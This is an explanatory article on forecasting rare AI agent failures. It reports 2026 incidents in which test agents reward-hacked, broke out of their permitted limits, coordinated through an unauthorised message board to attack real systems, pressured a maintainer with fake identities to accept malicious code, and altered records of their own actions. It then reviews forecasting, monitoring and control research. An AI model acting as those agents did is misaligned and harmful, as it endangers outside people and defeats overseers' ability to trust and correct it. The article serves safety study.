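Researchers have known for years about some of this behaviour, which they call reward hacking. A program trained to earn a reward may find a way to earn it without doing the task. ExploitGym had already estimated that 30–40% of its target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way. In OpenAI's own tests, 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI's earlier results therefore showed which tasks were most likely to cause trouble, but not what kind.

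After the incident, OpenAI also examined the records of a training run that had contributed to the research model. Agents probed beyond their permitted limits more and more often as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly flat, which hid a sharp rise in the more serious kind, such as sharing data.

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, most of them extremely long. They left much of the reading to other agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. METR warns that these agents made mistakes and may have described the attackers too charitably. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the conclusions about motives.

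### Nineteen actions in ten test runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar surprise in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise on simulated networks, with seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools, but did not anticipate that they would use it to act against real people. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the exercise.

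| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used several fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real harm, but says only human vigilance prevented harm in several cases.

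Agents using Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise in 21% of their runs, but this percentage is weak evidence about other settings. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used instructions it had left, so the runs were not independent. AISI had also switched off safeguards, and errors in some of the exercise's instructions made it look impossible to solve as intended. Those errors don't fully explain the behaviour, because agents sometimes acted this way even when they had what they needed. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

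The incidents seem unlikely to have been a publicity stunt for the developers' products, although the law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators wondered whether they were. AISI sells no models, and METR took no payment for its investigation, although it accepted free computing credits. The stronger objection is that both incidents happened under unusual test conditions. To learn what they imply for ordinary use, developers need a way to forecast behaviour they have rarely or never seen.

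### Why a thousand clean tests prove little

Suppose that an agent does something dangerous in one task out of 100,000. In 1,000 independent tests, the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000 = 1%.

Suppose an agent shows a harmful behaviour in one of every 100,000 uses on average, and its developer tests it a thousand times. The developer will almost certainly not see the behaviour and may conclude that the agent is safe. In a million uses, however, the expected number of cases is ten, and the chance of having none is about one in 22,000. The developer would need about 300,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once beforehand. A thousand clean tests show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 0.3%, which could still mean 3,000 cases in a million uses.

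The risk also depends on how long a task lasts. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of crossing a limit in each hour of work, it will do so in about one in a thousand one-hour tests, but in nearly 10% of 100-hour tasks. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked, so short tests would have understated the danger.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases

A test with no failures still contains information, because some queries come closer to causing one than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences to forecast failures across a much larger number of queries. It starts from each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single answer to it will show the unwanted behaviour. When the behaviour is producing a specific sentence, this probability can be calculated without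 waiting for the sentence to appear, by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word.

They then convert each probability to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events, implies that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for high scores

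ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

The highest score among n queries is roughly the one that a share 1/n of all queries exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives the forecast

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a,

and p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) converts it back to a probability. Jones and colleagues estimate a and b by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The top 1% have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% at least one in 10,000. A line through these two points has a = −5.68 and b = −19.5, and gives these forecasts:

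| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 1 in 464 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 (forecast) |

If the developer had collected only one answer to each of the 1,000 queries, the test would almost certainly not have revealed the behaviour. Yet the forecast is that a million queries will include one that produces it about once in every 15 attempts.

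Jones and colleagues tried this on models from Anthropic, where most of them worked. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared the forecasts with results from much larger samples. They also tested for misaligned actions, meaning choices that go against the developers' wishes. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that turn a model into, say, a medical or sales assistant. They asked the model multiple-choice questions in which one answer would give it more power, keep it running or move its data elsewhere.

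For comparison, they used a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The table gives the average errors as factors, so a factor of 10 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| What they forecast | Extreme-value method | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of a given harmful sentence in 10,000 to 90,000 requests | 50 | 250 |
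| Share of requests that often elicit a harmful keyword | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful sentence in up to 500,000 requests, from a sample of 1,000 | 20 | 300 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 11 | 13,000 |

Those forecasts were off by a factor of 50 on average, but 72% were within a factor of ten, which suggests that a minority missed very badly. A forecast within a factor of ten is still useful, because it can separate a risk of one in a million from one in a thousand. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates, and the extreme-value method underestimated the highest probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

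On the multiple-choice questions, the method's forecast of the highest probability was wrong by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error rose to 14 points, against 18 for the simpler method, on questions where no system prompt in the test sample had led the model to favour the misaligned answer. These are the cases where developers most need the forecast. In a smaller experiment, the researchers looked for any useful harmful answer instead of one fixed sentence. This required collecting at least 100 answers to each request, and they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst request would succeed in more than half of attempts.

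An alternative is to search for failures directly, as engineers did with the prototypes of ACAS X. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search can find failures too rare to matter, or miss real ones by covering the wrong cases. Their own method relies on later queries resembling the tested ones, but attackers change their requests when the first ones fail. The researchers checked the method only on samples up to about a thousand times the size of the test, while popular models answer billions of queries. They suggest drawing test queries from past use and updating the forecast while the model is in service, which would help with gradual changes.

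The probability of an unwanted behaviour is also hard to calculate for agents because someone has to define the behaviour first. Before July, OpenAI would have had to think of "starts a message board" as a behaviour to test for. Each measurement would mean repeating a task that might take an agent many hours, instead of collecting a short answer.

### Predicting success from demands and abilities

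Another kind of forecast predicts whether a model will succeed at a task it has never tried. As with the six imaginary self-driving cars, an average score is a poor guide to this. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) instead measures what each question requires and compares it with what the model can do.

GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and how unusual the question is. The ratings run from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. A separate score measures how hard the answer is to guess. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample of the questions.

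A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions where no other demand is higher. For example, one large Llama model from Meta had an ability of 4.3 in natural science, so it would usually answer questions at level 3 correctly and fail more than half at level 5. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2.

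Zhou and colleagues turned this into a probability by training a small statistical program for each of 15 models, using only the 19 numbers for each question and whether the model had answered it correctly. They judged the predictions by a ranking score and a calibration error. The ranking score is the chance that a question the model got right received a higher prediction than one it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The calibration error is the average gap between the predicted and actual success rates. They compared the results with those of a language model they had trained, using much more computation, to predict success from the text of the questions.

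| Questions | Ranking score, from demands | Calibration error, from demands | Ranking score, from text | Calibration error, from text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.08 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.12 |

The two methods ranked questions equally well on familiar tasks. The demand ratings were more useful on new tasks, presumably because "needs difficult logic" means the same thing in any subject, while a phrase that helps predict results on one benchmark may not help on another. Their score of 0.75 on new tasks still means that the program ranked a success and a failure in the wrong order a quarter of the time.

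The decline was steepest for models that write out long reasoning before answering, as the agents in the 2026 incidents did. For OpenAI's o1, the ranking score fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues think their collection had too few questions hard enough to show where the best models fail. They expect harder and more varied questions would close much of the gap. Today's models are far stronger than o1, so the scales would need higher levels to cover them.

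These predictions estimate whether an agent will succeed, not how it will behave along the way, but they could still have helped in July because the agents that caused trouble were mostly stuck on tasks they could not solve. A developer could withhold any task with a predicted chance of success below 1%, or monitor agents more closely when they are given such a task. Withholding these tasks would weaken a test of a new model's limits, which needs tasks that earlier models failed. Closer monitoring would keep them in the test.

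### Testing agents as customers use them

Developers can also run agents in a copy of the setting that customers use and count what goes wrong. After the incident, OpenAI did a limited version of this by repeating ExploitGym tasks with the instructions and surrounding software from its products instead of the simpler ones it had used for research. In preliminary experiments, the agents' tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its previous level.

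This is reassuring about customers' agents, but it also shows that a rate measured in one setting is a poor guide to the rate in another. Suppose agents attacked outside systems in 5% of research runs and 0.05% of runs with the product's settings. A million such tasks run with the product's settings would still produce 500 attacks. Ordinary customers rarely set impossible hacking tasks, so the real number would probably be far lower, but this experiment can't show how much lower. A fuller simulation would use a sample of customers' real tasks, with imitation websites and accounts so that a mistake could do no harm.

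OpenAI also ran its current monitoring system, which reads an agent's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, on records of the incident. OpenAI says the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Like Uber when it simulated the Tempe crash, OpenAI tested its remedy on an event it had already studied. The result also doesn't show how often the system raises false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless runs, a million harmless runs would produce 1,000 false alarms, which would take 500 hours to check at half an hour each.

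### Agents that recognise a test

Every forecast of this kind assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. If a model can tell that it is in a test and behaves better as a result, then

measured rate = (1 − s) × true rate,

where s is the share of tests that it recognises, assuming it never misbehaves in those. A model that recognises 90% of its tests would look ten times as safe as it is. More tests of the same kind would not correct this error. The extrapolation by Jones and colleagues would inherit it as well, because it starts from probabilities measured in tests.

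In July, knowing they were in a test seems to have made the agents behave worse. They wrote constantly about how the scorer might judge them, and attacked a real company partly because of this. An agent might also harm real people because it mistakes them for part of an exercise. AISI could not establish how far its agents believed they were in a fictional scenario, and calls the evidence mixed. Unless developers know what an agent believed about its situation, they can't tell whether a test result is too high or too low.

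Agents can also tamper with the evidence of what they did. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, an agent had made the record show something other than what it did. The cases it found were all small experiments that were easy to spot, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones. OpenAI replies that the agents were open about these attempts in their written reasoning, and that none of the attempts it observed changed the records its graders and monitors use. Reading the reasoning therefore helps detect such attempts, as long as it continues to match what the agents do.

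### From single agents to groups

The message board changed what OpenAI's agents did. Tests of each agent alone could have found few that would attack another company. One agent paused after writing that attacking real systems was unauthorised, but continued when another posted "GO". Others used up their own chance of passing the test by running experiments that might help the rest. METR found that one agent coordinated much of the work and sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, nine had received work that originated with that agent.

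Some agents refused to take part and left, describing the activity as unethical, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data. But a group can misbehave even when some of its members refuse. If each agent has a one in 10,000 chance of starting a message board on its own, a test of 100 isolated agents would almost certainly find no agent that does this, but among 20,000 agents there is an 86% chance that at least one will. The outcome then depends on how many others join, which a test of isolated agents can't measure.

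The method of Jones and colleagues has the same gap. They calculate the chance of at least one failure in n queries as

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ),

which assumes that one answer doesn't change the probability of the next. On the message board, each success made further successes more likely, much as each sale led to more selling in the flash crash. AISI saw a small version of this when later agents reused what an earlier one had left behind.

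OpenAI trains its agents to divide up work through an official channel, and it thinks they learned from this to communicate and cooperate without one. Developers could test for such cooperation by placing one misbehaving agent among many ordinary copies in a closed setting and counting how many follow it as the group grows. In the July attack, 700 of 1,200 agents joined, but this figure can't replace the test because all 1,200 had already found the message board and chosen to use it.

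### What the developers changed

OpenAI paused some of its training. It now requires agents' reasoning to be monitored in all training and tests where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. After one of the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. In July, 11 days passed between the first message on the new board and the alert that led to the investigation. The company is also isolating its tests more strictly and training agents to stop when a task is broken, to distrust instructions from other agents, and to stay within their permissions during long tasks.

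AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. It now requires a specific reason for giving agents internet access in a test, and is introducing monitors that can block an action during a test. It also checks that each task can be solved as intended. These measures don't require anyone to predict exactly what an agent will do.

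It is harder to tell whether the new training will work, because agents that have learned to stop at one kind of broken task may not recognise another. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators to examine what causes such incidents, including whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address it. METR's own investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned remedies.
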